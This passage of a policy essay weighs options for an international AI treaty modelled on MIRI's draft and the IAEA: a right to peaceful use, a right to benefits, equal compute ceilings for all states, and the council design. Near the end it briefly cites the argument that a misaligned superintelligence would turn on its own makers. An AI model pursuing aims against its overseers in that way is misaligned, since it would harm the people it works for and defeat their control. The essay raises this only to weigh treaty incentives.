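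A government could also complain that a right with so many conditions gives it nothing. Firm procedures in the treaty could address this complaint. Under MIRI's first draft, a developer could go ahead with a medium-sized run if the agency did not answer its request within 30 days. However, the agency could extend that period as often as it liked, and MIRI dropped the rule in the revised version. Restoring the rule with a limit on extensions would give smaller states a practical benefit without raising the cap.

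No treaty wording would make a state comply if it were determined not to. Brundage points out in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that an agency cannot by itself tell governments what to do about a country that refuses the rules. That is true whether or not the treaty includes a right to peaceful use.

Under a **right to benefits**, states would give up frontier training and get a claim to its results. This fits what many governments asked for in 2026 and resembles American policy ideas. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended that the United States offer other countries access to useful AI applications so that they would want less frontier compute of their own.

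The obvious drawback is dependence on the supplier, which could cut off a hosted model in a political dispute. Unlike a fuel supplier, it might also see what the customer's ministries and hospitals were using the model for. A reserve like the IAEA's fuel bank would not remove this dependence, because a government relies on an AI service every day and cannot stockpile a few years' supply.

The best reply is to put some of the capacity in the recipient's country but keep it small. A thousand chips could run a good model for many public services but would take almost eight years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. They could still complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a month, so they would need monitoring, and better algorithms would shorten both times. The offer would also have to be worth accepting. The UAE gave up enrichment because it got reactors, and nobody has yet offered a comparable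 package for AI.

A ceiling that bound the United States and China as tightly as Zambia would answer the complaint about discrimination better than any statement of rights, and it would be consistent with China's claim to "equal" rights in AI. But the United States and China would still have an advantage, because they would keep the models they had already trained above the ceiling, along with their skilled people and most of the chip industry. MIRI's limit on further training would stop them from improving those models much, and the treaty could require them to share access. A council with elected members would answer the rest of the complaint better than one in which two members held vetoes, though it would decide somewhat more slowly. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, warns that differences between members have often produced deadlock at the IAEA. Frequent deadlock would make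 it impossible to maintain a cap that has to be lowered every year.

The leading states are the bigger obstacle. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, by a co-author of MIRI's treaty, partly answers this by arguing that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, whereas a misaligned superintelligence, one that does not share its makers' aims, would kill its owner too. A government that believed this would lose nothing by accepting the same ceiling as everyone else. The Trump administration does not believe it, and until an American government does, equal limits are probably the hardest of the four to obtain.
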